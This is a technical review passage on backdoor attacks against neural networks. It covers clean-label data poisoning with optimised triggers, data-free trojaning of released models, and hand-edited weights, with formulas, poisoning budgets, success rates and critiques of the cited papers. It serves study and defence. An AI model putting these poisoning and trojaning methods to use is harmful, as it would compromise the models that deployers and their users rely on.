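Chen and colleagues tried a filter that discards the 5% of images furthest from the average image, and it removed none of the poisoned ones. But that filter ignores the labels. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) trained a classifier on 1,024 trusted images and used it to rank a CIFAR-10 training set of 50,000 images, 100 of them poisoned, by loss, which is high when a label doesn't fit. The 300 images with the highest loss included about 20 poisoned ones, whereas 300 chosen at random would include 0.6 on average. The 20 images were often obviously mislabelled, so anyone who looked at them would probably suspect an attack.

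The attacker could instead add the trigger only to images that already belong to the target class, but this hardly works on its own. When Turner and colleagues poisoned a quarter of each class in turn (1,250 images), the attack exceeded 50% success for only one of the ten classes. The network can already recognise a bird with a sticker as a bird, so learning the sticker barely reduces the loss.

*Narcissus* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) measured how much correct labels weaken an attack. With 25 poisoned CIFAR-10 images, the patch trigger from *BadNets* worked on 88.12% of test images when the poisoned images had wrong labels and 2.60% when they had correct ones. *HalluProbe* (2026), a paper on defences, likewise describes clean-label attacks as generally weaker but stealthier.

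### Making the original content harder to learn

Turner and colleagues solved this by damaging the evidence that the network would otherwise use. Before adding the trigger, the attacker changes each image slightly so that it is hard to classify correctly:

x_adv = argmax L(F(x′; θ), y), over all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

Here y is the true label, F is a model the attacker has trained and ε limits the size of the change. The result is an adversarial example, which the attacker puts in the training set instead of feeding it to a trained model. The image still looks like a bird to a person, and its label is still "bird". The change makes the bird hard for the network to recognise, so the network learns the trigger, which is easier.

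They set ε to 300, measured as the Euclidean distance between the two images, which is a typical change of about 5 levels out of 255 in each colour value. Every image they inspected still matched its label. With 75 poisoned images, or 0.15% of the training set, the attack exceeded 50% success for half the classes. A second method used an image generator to blend each picture towards another class. It was less effective, perhaps because the blends were blurry and had few clear features for the trigger to compete with.

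Turner and colleagues also tested their explanation for why the network learns the trigger. When they removed the trigger from the poisoned images, the loss on those images stayed high throughout training, so the network was relying on the trigger to classify them. Clean accuracy did not noticeably change unless the attacker poisoned every image in the class, in which case the network could no longer recognise the class without the trigger.

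A fainter trigger needed at least 300 images. The attacker could compensate by showing the trigger at full strength when the model was in use, which raised the success rate to nearly 100% wherever the faint trigger's rate had exceeded 20%.

The attacker in the main experiments can't control the victim's training but knows a lot about it, including the architecture, the training procedure and the kind of data. The attacker also needs a surrogate model to compute the changes to the training data.

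### Imitating a mislabelled image

Turner and colleagues' poisoned images contain the trigger. Two later attacks keep it out of the training data by making correctly labelled images affect training the same way that mislabelled images with the trigger would.

In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2020), Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash match features, the internal values that a network computes from an image. Suppose the attacker wants the model to classify dogs with a sticker as birds. The attacker alters a bird picture z, within a small limit, to minimise

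‖φ(z) − φ(T(s))‖

where s is a picture of a dog, T adds the sticker and φ computes the features. To a person the result is a bird, but to the network it is close to a dog with a sticker. Training the network to call it a bird therefore brings stickered dogs into the bird class as well.

*Sleeper Agent* (2022), by Souri, Fowl and colleagues, matches gradients instead. An example changes a network's weights only through its gradient, so if an altered bird picture produces nearly the same gradient as a picture of a dog with a sticker, labeled "bird", it should have nearly the same effect on training.

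According to Zeng and colleagues, both methods make strong assumptions. The feature-matching attack needs a feature extractor, and its original tests covered only victims who fine-tuned an extractor the attacker already knew. Gradient matching works on networks trained from scratch, but the attacker needs either the victim's model or at least one surrogate trained on data from all classes. Both attacks are also source-specific.

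Zeng and colleagues reran both attacks on CIFAR-10 with 25 poisoned images, or 0.05% of the data. Feature matching succeeded on 4.87% of images from the source class, and gradient matching on 6.00%, so neither attack suits somebody who can contribute only a few images. These results are weak evidence of how well the attacks work with the budgets they were designed for, since most earlier studies poisoned 5% to 20% of the data.

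### Designing the trigger around the target class

In all the clean-label attacks above, the attacker chooses an arbitrary trigger and then finds a way to make the network learn it. Zeng and colleagues optimise the trigger itself, and their attacker needs training data from the target class only. For example, the attacker could be someone who contributes photographs of their own face to a shared dataset and has no access to anyone else's. The attacker also knows the general task and can collect public images related to it.

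The attacker first trains a surrogate on public images, which in the experiments had no classes in common with the victim's data, and then fine-tunes it briefly on the target-class images. The next step is to find a single pattern δ that makes the surrogate more confident about every image of the target class t:

δ = argmin Σ L(F_s(x + δ), t), summed over the target-class images x

F_s is the surrogate model, and the pattern δ may change each colour value by at most 16 levels out of 255. The attacker adds δ to a few target-class images, keeps their labels and sends them to the victim. Once the model is in use, the attacker applies the pattern at three times the strength.

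| Dataset | Poisoned images | Success, optimised trigger, correct labels | Best success, arbitrary trigger, wrong labels | Clean accuracy, poisoned / honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 25 (0.05%) | 97.36% | 88.12% | 95.20% / 95.59% |
| PubFig (faces) | 3 (0.024%) | 99.89% | 30.17% | 93.28% / 93.64% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 50 (0.05%) | 85.81% | 0.47% | 64.65% / 64.82% |

With these small budgets, a well-designed trigger helped the attacker more than wrong labels did. So clean-label attacks are weaker than attacks that use wrong labels when both have the same trigger, but not when the attacker can optimise it. The evidence covers only one target class in each dataset.

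### Smaller budgets in 2025 and 2026

The attack by Feng and colleagues (December 2025) needs even fewer samples. It exploits the gaps between classes, where clean training examples are so sparse that a handful of poisoned ones can move the decision boundary. The attacker optimises a faint pattern that makes images from all classes produce nearly the same features in a surrogate model. Because real images of different classes have different features, these shared features tend to fall in a gap. The victim then trains on a few images that carry the pattern and the target label, and the target class expands to cover the gap.

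Feng and colleagues derive how quickly this should work. Suppose the target class starts at most ε behind at the common point. Each of k poisoned samples independently increases its score relative to the true class by μ on average, and no single sample changes it by more than B. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of independent quantities, the probability that the total gain is below kμ/2 is at most

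exp(−kμ² / 8B²)

Once kμ/2 exceeds ε, the attack's probability of failure therefore shrinks exponentially as k grows. The proof assumes a linear classifier on top of the features, a strongly convex loss and independent effects from each sample. Deep networks don't generally meet these conditions, so the proof explains the idea but doesn't guarantee the result for them.

The experiments poisoned 0.01% of the training data, which is five images on CIFAR-10. The clean-label version succeeded on 94% to 100% of triggered images with three convolutional networks, an older but still common type of image classifier. The paper describes the loss of clean accuracy as negligible, but these networks lost 2.2 to 7.6 percentage points on Tiny-ImageNet. A loss that large is hard to explain with ten poisoned images out of 100,000, especially as the theory predicts a loss proportional to the share of poisoned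 data.

The comparison with older attacks is also uncertain. Feng and colleagues report that the *BadNets* attack needs a poisoning rate of at least 7% to exceed 90% success, but Turner and colleagues found it very effective on CIFAR-10 with 75 poisoned images, or 0.15% of the training set.

*Checkerboard* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that doesn't use the surrogate. Its trigger is a fine checkerboard that alternately brightens and darkens neighbouring pixels by 10 levels out of 255. To design it, the attacker only has to know that the victim model classifies natural images.

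The reasoning starts from the idea that a trigger is easy to learn if it is large compared with the natural variation between images. Measuring that variation would require data, so Yang and colleagues substitute a general fact, that neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to be similar. They then look for the pattern g, with a value gᵢ between −1 and 1 at each pixel, that maximises

λ Σ (gᵢ − gⱼ)² + β Σ gᵢ²

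where the first sum covers all pairs of horizontal or vertical neighbours, and λ and β are positive. No squared difference can exceed 4 and no gᵢ² can exceed 1. A checkerboard reaches both limits everywhere, because every pixel is at one extreme and all its neighbours are at the other. So it is the best pattern by this measure, whatever the values of λ and β.

With 20 correctly labeled poisoned CIFAR-10 images, a checkerboard trigger worked on 95.72% of test images, and clean accuracy was no lower than that of an unpoisoned network. With one poisoned image, the trigger worked on 74.41%. Unpoisoned networks put at most 5.2% of images with the checkerboard in the target class, so the poisoned networks had learned the response from the poisoned data. Random noise of the same strength reached only 0.64%. A trigger that Yang and colleagues calculated from the entire training set did slightly worse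 than the checkerboard, at 93.48%, so access to the data would not have helped the attacker in this case.

The attack was harder on larger images. On 100 classes from ImageNet, it succeeded 83.76% of the time with 520 images and 59.23% with 460. The 520 images are 0.4% of the dataset but 40% of the target class. Yang and colleagues also let the attacker choose images from the whole target class and replace them with altered copies, which an ordinary contributor could not do.

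Their tests show a large advantage over earlier clean-label attacks, but they used a budget that suits their own method. The *Narcissus* attack scored 0.53% in their CIFAR-10 test, while Zeng and colleagues had reported 97.36%. The new test used 20 images instead of 25, a different target class and a fainter pattern in training. It also omitted Zeng and colleagues' step of strengthening the pattern threefold when the attack is used.

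### How weak is a "data-only" attacker?

None of these attackers controls the victim's training, but most need more than the ability to submit data. The table lists what each one uses to design the attack.

| Attack | Data the attacker needs | Surrogate model? |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | similar images to add the trigger to | no |
| Turner and colleagues | similar data from all classes | yes |
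| Saha and colleagues | source and target classes, or all classes if the victim trains from scratch | yes, ideally the victim's own feature extractor |
| Souri and colleagues | all classes | yes, one or several |
| Zeng and colleagues | target class, plus related public images | yes |
| Feng and colleagues | a small dataset, similar to the victim's or public | yes |
| Yang and colleagues | target class | no |

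In the 2017 experiments, Chen and colleagues took the images to be poisoned from the same collection of videos as the victim's training images, though they kept the two sets separate. This gave some help even to the attacker with no access to the training data. An attacker with unrelated photographs might do worse.

Tajalli and colleagues assume much more in the "black-box" version of their attack on tabular data. The attacker doesn't know the victim's architecture but has the full training set, and trains a model on it to design the trigger. This fits somebody who publishes a dataset, but not somebody who adds a few rows to another person's. *CBV* (2026) makes a similar assumption for models that process images and text together. Its attacker publishes a poisoned dataset and knows nothing about the victim's architecture or training, but uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator,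 to create the poison.

An attacker who trains a surrogate has to guess the victim's architecture, but a wrong guess usually weakens the attack less than one might expect. Turner and colleagues computed their image changes on a different type of network, trained on another dataset with the same ten classes. The attack became weaker but still clearly beat only adding a trigger to target-class images. Zeng and colleagues tested nine combinations of surrogate and victim architectures on CIFAR-10, with 25 poisoned images each.

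| Surrogate | Victim: ResNet-18 | Victim: GoogLeNet | Victim: EfficientNet-B0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 97.36% | 99.55% | 99.97% |
| GoogLeNet | 99.50% | 100% | 100% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 82.05% | 100% | 87.82% |

The EfficientNet-B0 victim was more vulnerable to triggers made with either of the other two networks as the surrogate than to triggers made with a surrogate of its own type. GoogLeNet, the most accurate of the three at its normal task, was the best surrogate throughout. Zeng and colleagues think this is because their trigger points towards the middle of the target class. That direction depends mostly on what the class looks like, and less on where a particular network's decision boundaries lie.

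All three are convolutional networks, but Feng and colleagues also attacked transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, using triggers designed on a convolutional surrogate. On CIFAR-10, the clean-label attack succeeded on 88.1% to 90.2% of images in the black-box setting, modestly below the 93.8% to 97.3% it achieved when the surrogate matched the victim.

Attackers who don't use a surrogate avoid this problem, but their success still depends on the victim model. With 20 images, Yang and colleagues' attack had a success rate of at least 89% on four convolutional networks, but only 50.23% and 35.77% on two transformers. With 100 images, the rates on the transformers rose to 76.06% and 53.58%.

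Chen and colleagues needed very different numbers of poisoned images when they attacked a second face recogniser, whose owner had downloaded a pretrained network and retrained only the last layer. The random-noise pattern needed 11 images instead of 115. The faint purple sunglasses had needed 57 images for more than 90% success on the first recogniser, but on the second their success rate was 85.44% with 577 images and 95.12% with 1,154. An attacker who can't see the victim's system therefore can't tell how many samples will be enough.

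The attacker also has to anticipate how the victim prepares the images. Many developers randomly flip and crop training images. Flipping and cropping made Turner and colleagues' trigger almost useless when it was in one corner, and they fixed this by putting it in all four. Blurring is a bigger problem for the checkerboard because it averages neighbouring pixels, and a strong blur reduced the success rate on CIFAR-10 to nearly zero. Using squares two pixels wide and 100 poisoned images raised the rate to between 51% and 71%, but the attacker would have to expect the blur and make these changes before the victim started training.

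## What can an attacker do with a finished model and none of its training data?

An attacker who downloads a finished model can read and change every weight, but usually can't get the training data, because developers often keep it private. Unlike someone who poisons a dataset, this attacker doesn't have to act before training or guess what the victim will do with the data. *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2018) assumes an attacker with full access to the network but none to the training or test data. In its example, a company publishes a network for self-driving cars. The attacker downloads it, adds a trojan that makes the car do a U-turn when a special sign stands by the road, and republishes it. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) also notes that an attacker who has the weights can skip data poisoning and attack the model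 directly.

### Why simple retraining fails

The obvious approach is to take pictures from another source, add the trigger, give them the target label and continue training. Liu and colleagues tried this on VGG-Face, a public network that identifies 2,622 people. They used incremental learning, a family of methods for adding new abilities to a network while keeping the old ones. Their pictures came from Labeled Faces in the Wild, a public collection that shares no people with VGG-Face's training data.

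The retrained network put 99% of triggered faces from the new collection in the target class, but only 36% of triggered faces of people it was originally trained to recognize. Its accuracy on clean images fell by 4.5 percentage points to 73.5%.

The gap between 99% and 36% probably arises because the network classifies faces from its training set with high confidence and other faces with low confidence. In one demonstration, the original network recognised two people from its training set with 98% and 99% confidence, while its best guesses for two celebrities outside that set had confidences of 33% and 5%. Incremental learning makes small changes to the weights to preserve the network's existing behaviour, and small changes can't override a high-confidence prediction. Larger changes can, but without the original data nothing prevents them from damaging the network's normal behaviour.

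Liu and colleagues therefore use a trigger that already has a strong effect inside the network, so retraining has to change less. They also construct substitutes for the missing training data.

### Building the trigger from a neuron

The attack on VGG-Face aims to make the network identify any face stamped with the trigger as the actor A.J. Buckley. The attacker first chooses a mask M, which fixes the trigger's shape and position but not its colours. In this example the mask is shaped like the Apple logo, so M is 1 at every pixel inside the logo's outline and 0 everywhere else.

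The attacker then picks a layer inside the network and looks for a neuron that the trigger can easily influence. If W(j, n) is the weight from neuron j in the preceding layer to neuron n, the attacker selects

n* = argmax Σ |W(j, n)|, summed over all j

The attacker picks the neuron with the largest sum of absolute incoming weights. Liu and colleagues found that some poorly connected neurons barely respond to anything the attacker puts inside the mask. The rule is a shortcut because it uses only one layer of connections, but they say it works well enough in practice.

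The next step finds the colours. The attacker sets a high target value v for the selected neuron and fills the mask with random pixels, leaving the rest of the image at zero. Gradient descent then reduces the cost

cost(x) = Σ (vᵢ − fᵢ(x))², summed over the selected neurons

where fᵢ(x) is the value of neuron i when the network receives x. Each step changes the image by

x ← x − η (∂cost/∂x ∘ M)

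where η is the step size and ∘ multiplies the two arrays pixel by pixel. Multiplying by M keeps everything outside the logo at zero. This is the reverse of normal training, because the weights stay fixed and the input changes.

In the paper's illustration, a plain logo gives the selected neuron a value of 0.1. The attacker sets a target of 100 and optimises the logo, which becomes multicoloured and raises the value to 10. The squared difference from the target falls only from about 9,980 to 8,100, but the neuron's value is a hundred times higher, which is enough for the attack. In a test on another layer, the optimised trigger raised the chosen neuron from 0 to 107.06. Defenders can run a similar search on a suspect model to look for a trigger.

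### Reconstructing substitute training data

The attacker now needs examples that will keep the network's normal behaviour in place during retraining. Liu and colleagues compute one input for each class, again by gradient descent. For faces, they start from the average of many pictures in an unrelated public dataset. For each person c, they adjust the whole image to reduce

(1 − F_c(x))²

where F_c(x) is the network's confidence that x shows person c. In the paper's example, this confidence rises from 0.1 to 1. The final image usually looks nothing like the person, but Liu and colleagues report that it serves the same purpose in training as a real photograph.

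The raw images contain sharp differences between neighbouring pixels, and the retrained network might learn these as features. After each step, the attacker therefore replaces the image x with a smoother image y that minimises

½ Σ (xₙ − yₙ)² + λ V(y)

The first term keeps y close to x. V(y) adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, and λ sets how much smoothing to apply. In one comparison, clean accuracy was 71.4% with smoothing and 69.7% without it, a difference of 1.7 points, although the paper's text gives 2.7. Smoothing hardly affected the attack success rate, which was 98.5% with it and 98.9% without.

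### Connecting the trigger to the target

Each reconstructed image supplies two training examples. If the image stands for person B, the attacker labels the clean version as B and the version with the trigger as Buckley. The attacker then retrains only the layers between the selected neuron and the output.

Retraining strengthens the path from the selected neuron to Buckley's output. In the paper's illustration, the weight on this path grows from 0.5 to 1. Other weights leading to the same output shrink, which keeps the network from identifying clean faces as Buckley. Without the trigger, the retrained network still recognises the actress Abigail Breslin, who was in its training data. When her picture has the trigger, the network identifies her as Buckley, and it does the same with the two celebrities it had never seen.

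### Results on five networks

Liu and colleagues attacked networks for five tasks. The table shows the results for the four classifiers. "Original data" means the datasets that came with each network, which the attacker did not use, and "outside data" means similar data from other sources.

| Task | Trigger | Clean accuracy, original network | Clean accuracy, trojaned network | Attack success, original data | Attack success, outside data |
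|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying faces | patch, 7% of the image | 78.0% | 75.4% | 95.5% | 100% |
| Recognising spoken numbers | noise, 10% of the spectrogram | 99.0% | 96.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Estimating age from a face | patch, 7% of the image | 55.8% | 55.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Judging whether a sentence is positive | 5 words in an input of 64 | 79.0% | 75.5% | 90.8% | 88.6% |

Clean accuracy fell by 0.2 to 3.5 points. The sentence classifier gave the weakest result, and its success rate is somewhat inflated because it includes sentences that were already positive. If half the test sentences were positive and stayed that way, the trigger changed the answer on only 81.6% of the negative ones.

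The fifth network steers a car in a simulator and outputs a number between −1 and 1 instead of a class. The trigger was a picture on a roadside billboard, and the attackers trained the network to steer slightly to the right when the billboard was in view. The steering error on normal roads was 0.018 before and after the attack. With the billboard in view, it rose to 0.393, and in the demonstration the car left the track. This error measures how far the steering is from correct, so it can't be compared with the success rates in the table.

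### Errors in the published figures

The accuracy column in the paper's main results table must describe the trojaned networks, although the text says it describes the originals. The column lists 75.4% for the face network, and the detailed face results give that figure as the trojaned network's accuracy. Another experiment in the paper compares retrained networks with the originals, and its figures imply that the originals scored 78.0%, 99.0%, 55.8% and 79.0%. Adding the reported losses to the column gives exactly these numbers. For the face network, 75.4% plus the loss of 2.6 points is 78.0%.

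The stated running time is also wrong for the largest network. According to the text, the attack can trojan a very complex model within a day, but the timing table lists 5,000 minutes, or about three and a half days, for reconstructing the face data alone. Reconstruction took that long because the attacker needs an input for each of 2,622 people, at about two minutes per person. Generating the trigger took another 12.7 minutes and retraining took 218. The other four attacks each took between 1.7 and 7.1 hours in total. All the attacks ran on a laptop, so better hardware would presumably make them much faster.

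A third discrepancy concerns the trigger's transparency. The main table reports a 95.5% success rate for a face trigger it describes as 70% transparent, but the detailed results give only 36.2% at that transparency. The 95.5% probably comes from a trigger that was 30% transparent, since the tests of trigger shape seem to use that setting.

### What the attack depends on

Liu and colleagues varied the face attack in several ways. The success rates in this table are for people the network already knew.

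| Variation | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Size: 4% of the image | 55.2% | 71.5% |
| Size: 7% | 72.0% | 98.8% |
| Size: 10% | 78.0% | 100% |
| Shape: square | 71.7% | 86.8% |
| Shape: Apple logo | 75.4% | 95.5% |
| Shape: watermark across the image | 74.8% | 59.1% |
| Transparency: 0% | 72.0% | 98.8% |
| Transparency: 30% | 71.7% | 86.8% |
| Transparency: 50% | 72.0% | 59.2% |
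| Transparency: 70% | 71.8% | 36.2% |

A smaller trigger made the attack less reliable and also worsened the network's normal performance. With the smallest patch, clean accuracy was 22.8 points below the original network's, which a user would probably notice. The trigger's transparency had almost no effect on clean accuracy but a large effect on attack success. The watermark did badly because some layers of this network keep only the highest value in each region of the image. A thin pattern spread over the whole image is less likely to affect what passes through those layers than a compact patch is.

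The success rate for strangers was at least 91% in every row. An intruder trying to pass as someone else is probably a stranger to the face recogniser, so the higher figures may be the relevant ones for that attack. The lower figures matter if the attacker wants the trigger to work on people the system already recognises.

The choice of neuron also mattered. Liu and colleagues compared the neuron chosen by their rule with a random one from the same layer, which the trigger could not move from zero. Retraining with the random neuron still produced a trojan, but it worked on only 47.4% of known faces, compared with 91.6% for the selected neuron, and clean accuracy was 57.3% instead of 71.7%. The published comparison covers only one random neuron, so it doesn't show how much worse a typical one would be.

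Using every neuron in the layer instead of one lowered clean accuracy from 71.7% to 62.2% and attack success from 86.8% to 53.4%, because the attacker then has to include neurons that are hard to influence. The much smaller speech network did not have this problem.

In another test, the attacker optimised the trigger for the output neuron of the target class instead of a neuron inside the network. Both versions had a clean accuracy of 78.0%, but the trigger worked on 100% of known faces with the inner neuron and only 18.7% with the output neuron. Targeting the output neuron leaves no later layers to retrain, so the trigger is close to an ordinary adversarial patch on an unmodified network. On its own, this trigger gave the target class a confidence of 0.987, but it rarely outweighed the evidence from a real face. The comparison shows how much the attacker gains from changing the weights.

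The best layer was usually in the middle. Each neuron in a layer near the input receives input from only a small part of the image, so it responds to only part of the trigger. If the layer is near the output, few weights remain for retraining to adjust.

### Can the attacker use any logo?

An attacker might prefer an existing picture, such as a real company logo, because it would look less suspicious than an optimised patch. Liu and colleagues had little success with this. An arbitrary logo has only small effects, spread over many neurons, so retraining has to enlarge many weights to make the logo change the output. Retraining can't easily compensate for all of those changes on clean images.

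Two other designs gave the attacker part of the training data. In the first, the attacker used it to find neurons that responded to a given logo, then increased the weights from those neurons to the output. Clean accuracy was 65% and attack success was 64%. In the second, the attacker trained networks on increasingly large portions of the data and extrapolated the weights that the full dataset would produce. The most balanced version reached 64% clean accuracy and 68% attack success. In these designs, a little real data was therefore less useful than a reconstructed input for every class.

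Later work suggests that arbitrary triggers fail only under some conditions. *A Data-free Backdoor Injection Approach in Neural Networks* (Lv, Yue and colleagues, 2023) compared a plain four-colour square with an optimised trigger on CIFAR-10, using a different retraining method. When the trigger covered 4 × 4 pixels of a 32 × 32 image, the plain square succeeded on 51.97% of images and the optimised one on 90.77%. At 8 × 8 pixels, the rates were 99.71% and 99.42%. Optimising the trigger helped when it was small or faint, but not when it was large and solid.

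### When the victim retrains the model or filters its inputs

A victim who downloads the altered network may adapt it to another task. Liu and colleagues retrained the last two layers of the trojaned age network to classify people by gender. The adapted network was 76.2% accurate on clean images, close to the 76.7% of a network adapted from the original. On images with the trigger, its accuracy was 56.0%, compared with 74.8% for the network adapted from the original. As in the Swedish-sign test, the trigger still disrupted the adapted network, but the attacker could no longer choose which wrong answer it gave.

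The victim could also blur each image before classifying it. Liu and colleagues prepared for this by including blurred images with wrong labels in the retraining. Blurring with a 3 × 3 window still lowered attack success on known faces from 86.2% to 72.2%, while clean accuracy fell only from 68.95% to 67.35%. These figures don't support the paper's conclusion that blurring reduces both by about the same amount, leaving victims no reason to use it. But the attack still succeeded every time on strangers, so blurring would not have kept out an intruder. Reducing the number of colours in the image didn't help the victim either, and it raised attack success on known faces.

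An attacker who has some real data, which the main threat model rules out, can make the altered model look like an improvement. When Liu and colleagues added a dataset that a user might test the model on to the retraining data, the face network's accuracy on that dataset rose to 79.6%, 1.6 points above the original, but attack success on known faces dropped to 67.2%. They acknowledge that the higher score reflects overfitting, meaning that the network has learned those particular images and isn't necessarily better at classifying new ones.

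### Replacing the reconstructions with unrelated data

Reconstructing an input for every class is slow, and it assumes that the model has classes. Lv and colleagues avoid it by using data from other tasks, which can be as different as faces for a network that classifies objects. They use the released model itself to supply the correct behaviour. The attacker starts with G, a copy of the original network F, and changes its weights to reduce

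Σ L(G(x), F(x)) + λ Σ L(G(T(x)), t)

The first sum covers clean images from the substitute dataset and penalises G for giving different outputs from F. F has no sensible class for these images, but G only has to copy F's scores. The second sum installs the trojan by training G to give triggered images, T(x), the target label t. Lv and colleagues argue that the background of a triggered image matters little, because the network learns to respond to the trigger and treats the rest as noise.

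The first term is needed to preserve clean accuracy. Training two ImageNet classifiers without it, on celebrity faces with and without a trigger, produced trojans that worked almost perfectly, but clean accuracy fell to 0.1%. With the term included, training on the same kind of substitute data lowered clean accuracy by less than one point, and attack success was at least 99%.

The attacker also has to choose λ without real data for measuring clean accuracy. Lv and colleagues adjust it during training based on how similar the outputs of G and F are on the substitute data and how often the trigger works on that data. If the outputs are very similar but the trigger often fails, they increase λ. On CIFAR-10, a fixed λ reduced clean accuracy by 13.7 points, compared with about one point for the adjusted λ. Across image, text and tabular classifiers, the method achieved success rates of 94.46%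 to 100% and reduced clean accuracy by at most 1.98 points.

Lv and colleagues also compared their method with the 2018 attack on VGG-Face, using the same optimised trigger.

| Attack on VGG-Face | Clean accuracy | Attack success | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 75.4% | 95.5% | 5,230.7 minutes |
| Lv and colleagues | 76.85% | 96.86% | 14.03 minutes |

The times come from very different machines. Lv and colleagues used a server with a graphics processor and took the earlier figures from the 2018 paper because they could not reproduce its accuracy and success rate on their own system. They also measured a higher accuracy for the original VGG-Face network, 79.08% instead of 78.0%. Clean accuracy fell by nearly the same amount from each paper's own starting point, 2.6 points in 2018 and 2.2 points in 2023. The newer method's clearest advantage is that it does not need a separate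 optimisation for each class.

The substitute data in this comparison were photographs of other people's faces, which are closely related to the victim's task. The tests that used faces to attack object classifiers are better evidence that the attack works with unrelated data.

### Using a person's face as the trigger

An attacker who has to wear a patch or add pixels to a file needs some control over the input. *A Practical Trigger-Free Backdoor Attack on Neural Networks* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) removes this requirement. In its scenario, Alice isn't authorised to enter a building, but the face recogniser at the door can identify Candy, who is. The attacker downloads the recogniser, fine-tunes it on photographs of Alice labelled as Candy and republishes it. If the building's operator installs the altered version, Alice can enter.

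The paper calls this attack trigger-free because the attacker adds nothing to the image, but Alice's face is the trigger in the usual sense of the word. This makes the attack easy to use, but only for Alice, whereas a patch would work for anyone who wore it.

The attacker's only data are the photographs of Alice. Training on these alone would teach the network to give the answer "Candy" far too often, so Wang and colleagues minimise a sum of four terms:

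ℓ = ℓ_attack + α ℓ_outputs + β ℓ_attention + ℓ_weights

The first term rewards the answer "Candy" for Alice's photographs. The second keeps the altered network's class probabilities close to those of the original. The third compares maps of which parts of each image influence the two networks' decisions, and penalises differences. The last one discourages changes to important weights:

ℓ_weights = (λ/2) Σ Iᵢ (θ̂ᵢ − θᵢ)²

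Here θᵢ is an original weight, θ̂ᵢ is its new value, and Iᵢ estimates the weight's importance from how strongly it affects the original network's loss on the available photographs.

The two terms in this design conflict, because the first trains the network to change its output on Alice's photographs while the second trains it to keep the old output on the same photographs. Wang and colleagues found that a large α protected clean accuracy but greatly reduced attack success, and that the best settings differed between datasets. They chose among settings using clean test images, which an attacker with only Alice's photographs would not have.

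Wang and colleagues' face network could identify 20 people, and it classified 82.2% of clean images correctly. The attack on it took 84.6 seconds on a graphics processor. They present their main success rates in a chart and describe them as relatively high. They don't expect rates near 100%, because a face varies much more between photographs than a fixed patch does, and they consider the attack successful if its rate is comparable to the network's clean accuracy. By that standard, around 80% would be enough on this network, although the 2018 attack achieved over 95% on a network that could identify 2,622 people.

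Attack success and clean accuracy both improved on the face network when the attacker used other people's faces for the second and third terms. Extra images made little difference on CIFAR-100, where the images in different classes have less in common. Wang and colleagues also tried inputs reconstructed from the network, much as in 2018, and these improved the face attack without outside data.

### Models without fixed classes

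All the attacks above make the released model assign inputs containing the trigger to one of its existing classes. Two papers from 2025 deal with models that don't output classes.

*DarkHash* (Zhou, Deng and colleagues, 2025) attacks deep hashing, a method of image search. The network turns each image into a short string of bits, and the search returns the stored images with the most similar strings. The attacker has no list of the classes or their strings, so they pick a class from their own set of 2,000 public images and average the network's outputs for that class. They then train the last layers so that any image with the trigger produces an output close to that average. Leaving the earlier layers unchanged helps preserve normal search results.

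After the attack, the researchers ran 100 test queries to find out which of the victim's classes the trigger retrieved, and used that class as the target. The attacker therefore learns the target class only after the attack and does not choose it. They measured success with targeted mean average precision, which is high when images of the target class appear at the top of the search results. It averaged 80.2% over 120 combinations of network, dataset and settings, but ranged from 42% to almost 100%. The average is 77.9% without the quarter of combinations in which the attacker's images and the victim's data both came from ImageNet.

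Zhou and colleagues also replaced the public images with random noise. The score fell to between 43% and 61%. Normal search also got worse, with one network's precision on clean queries dropping from 72.0% to 50.4% or lower. The attack can therefore work without real images, but it is much weaker.

*Protocol-agnostic and Data-free Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models in RF Fingerprinting* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) attacks networks that identify wireless devices by small imperfections in their radio signals. The released model only turns a signal into a list of features, and the victim later trains a classifier on those features, so the attacker can't optimise a trigger for that classifier in advance. Instead, the attacker prepares several noise patterns and uses a small amount of unlabelled public data to retrain the model to give each pattern its own fixed list of features. The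 patterns are meant to cause different wrong answers, but the attacker can't control which device each one will imitate.

These attacks all count as "data-free", although each uses some data. The table shows what the attacker needs in addition to the released weights.

| Attack | Data the attacker uses | Can the attacker choose the payload in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | reconstructed inputs; for faces, public images for the starting point | yes |
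| Lv and colleagues | public data from another task or a similar one | yes |
| Wang and colleagues | photographs of the person who will be the trigger | yes |
| Zhou and colleagues | 2,000 public images, and queries to the altered model | no |
| Zhao and colleagues | a small set of unlabelled public signals | no |

*DF-LoGiT* (2026) uses "data-free" more strictly, for an attack that rewrites a vision transformer's weights with no data and no training. *Data Free Backdoor Attacks* (2024) likewise modifies a few of a classifier's parameters directly.

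## Can a trojan be installed without any training?

An attacker can install a trojan without retraining the victim's model, by editing its weights by hand, adding parts to the network, or flipping bits in memory while the model runs. Some of these attacks still train something else, such as a small add-on network or a surrogate. A paper from October 2026 claims similar control over a model that the attacker hasn't changed.

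### Setting the weights by hand

Hong, Carlini and Kurakin, in *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2022), assume the attacker is an outside trainer who knows the architecture and every weight. The attacker takes a working model and edits some of its weights without changing its architecture. The attack requires a few samples of the same kind as the training data, but not the training data itself.

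Every trained network has neurons that contribute little to its normal answers. The attacker makes some of these respond to the trigger and connects them to the target class. In the fully connected layers, this takes five steps.

1. The attacker sets each neuron's output to zero in turn and measures accuracy on about 100 samples. Neurons that the network can do without are candidates.
2. The attacker runs the samples with and without the trigger and compares the values that each candidate produces. The attack uses the 3% to 10% of neurons in each layer where the two sets of values overlap least.
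3. The attacker increases the weights leading into these neurons until the overlap is below 1%. If both sets follow normal distributions with the same spread, their averages are then about 5.2 standard deviations apart.
4. The attacker adjusts each neuron's bias, a constant added to its input, so that the neuron stays silent on clean inputs.
5. The attacker increases the weights from these neurons to the output for the target class.

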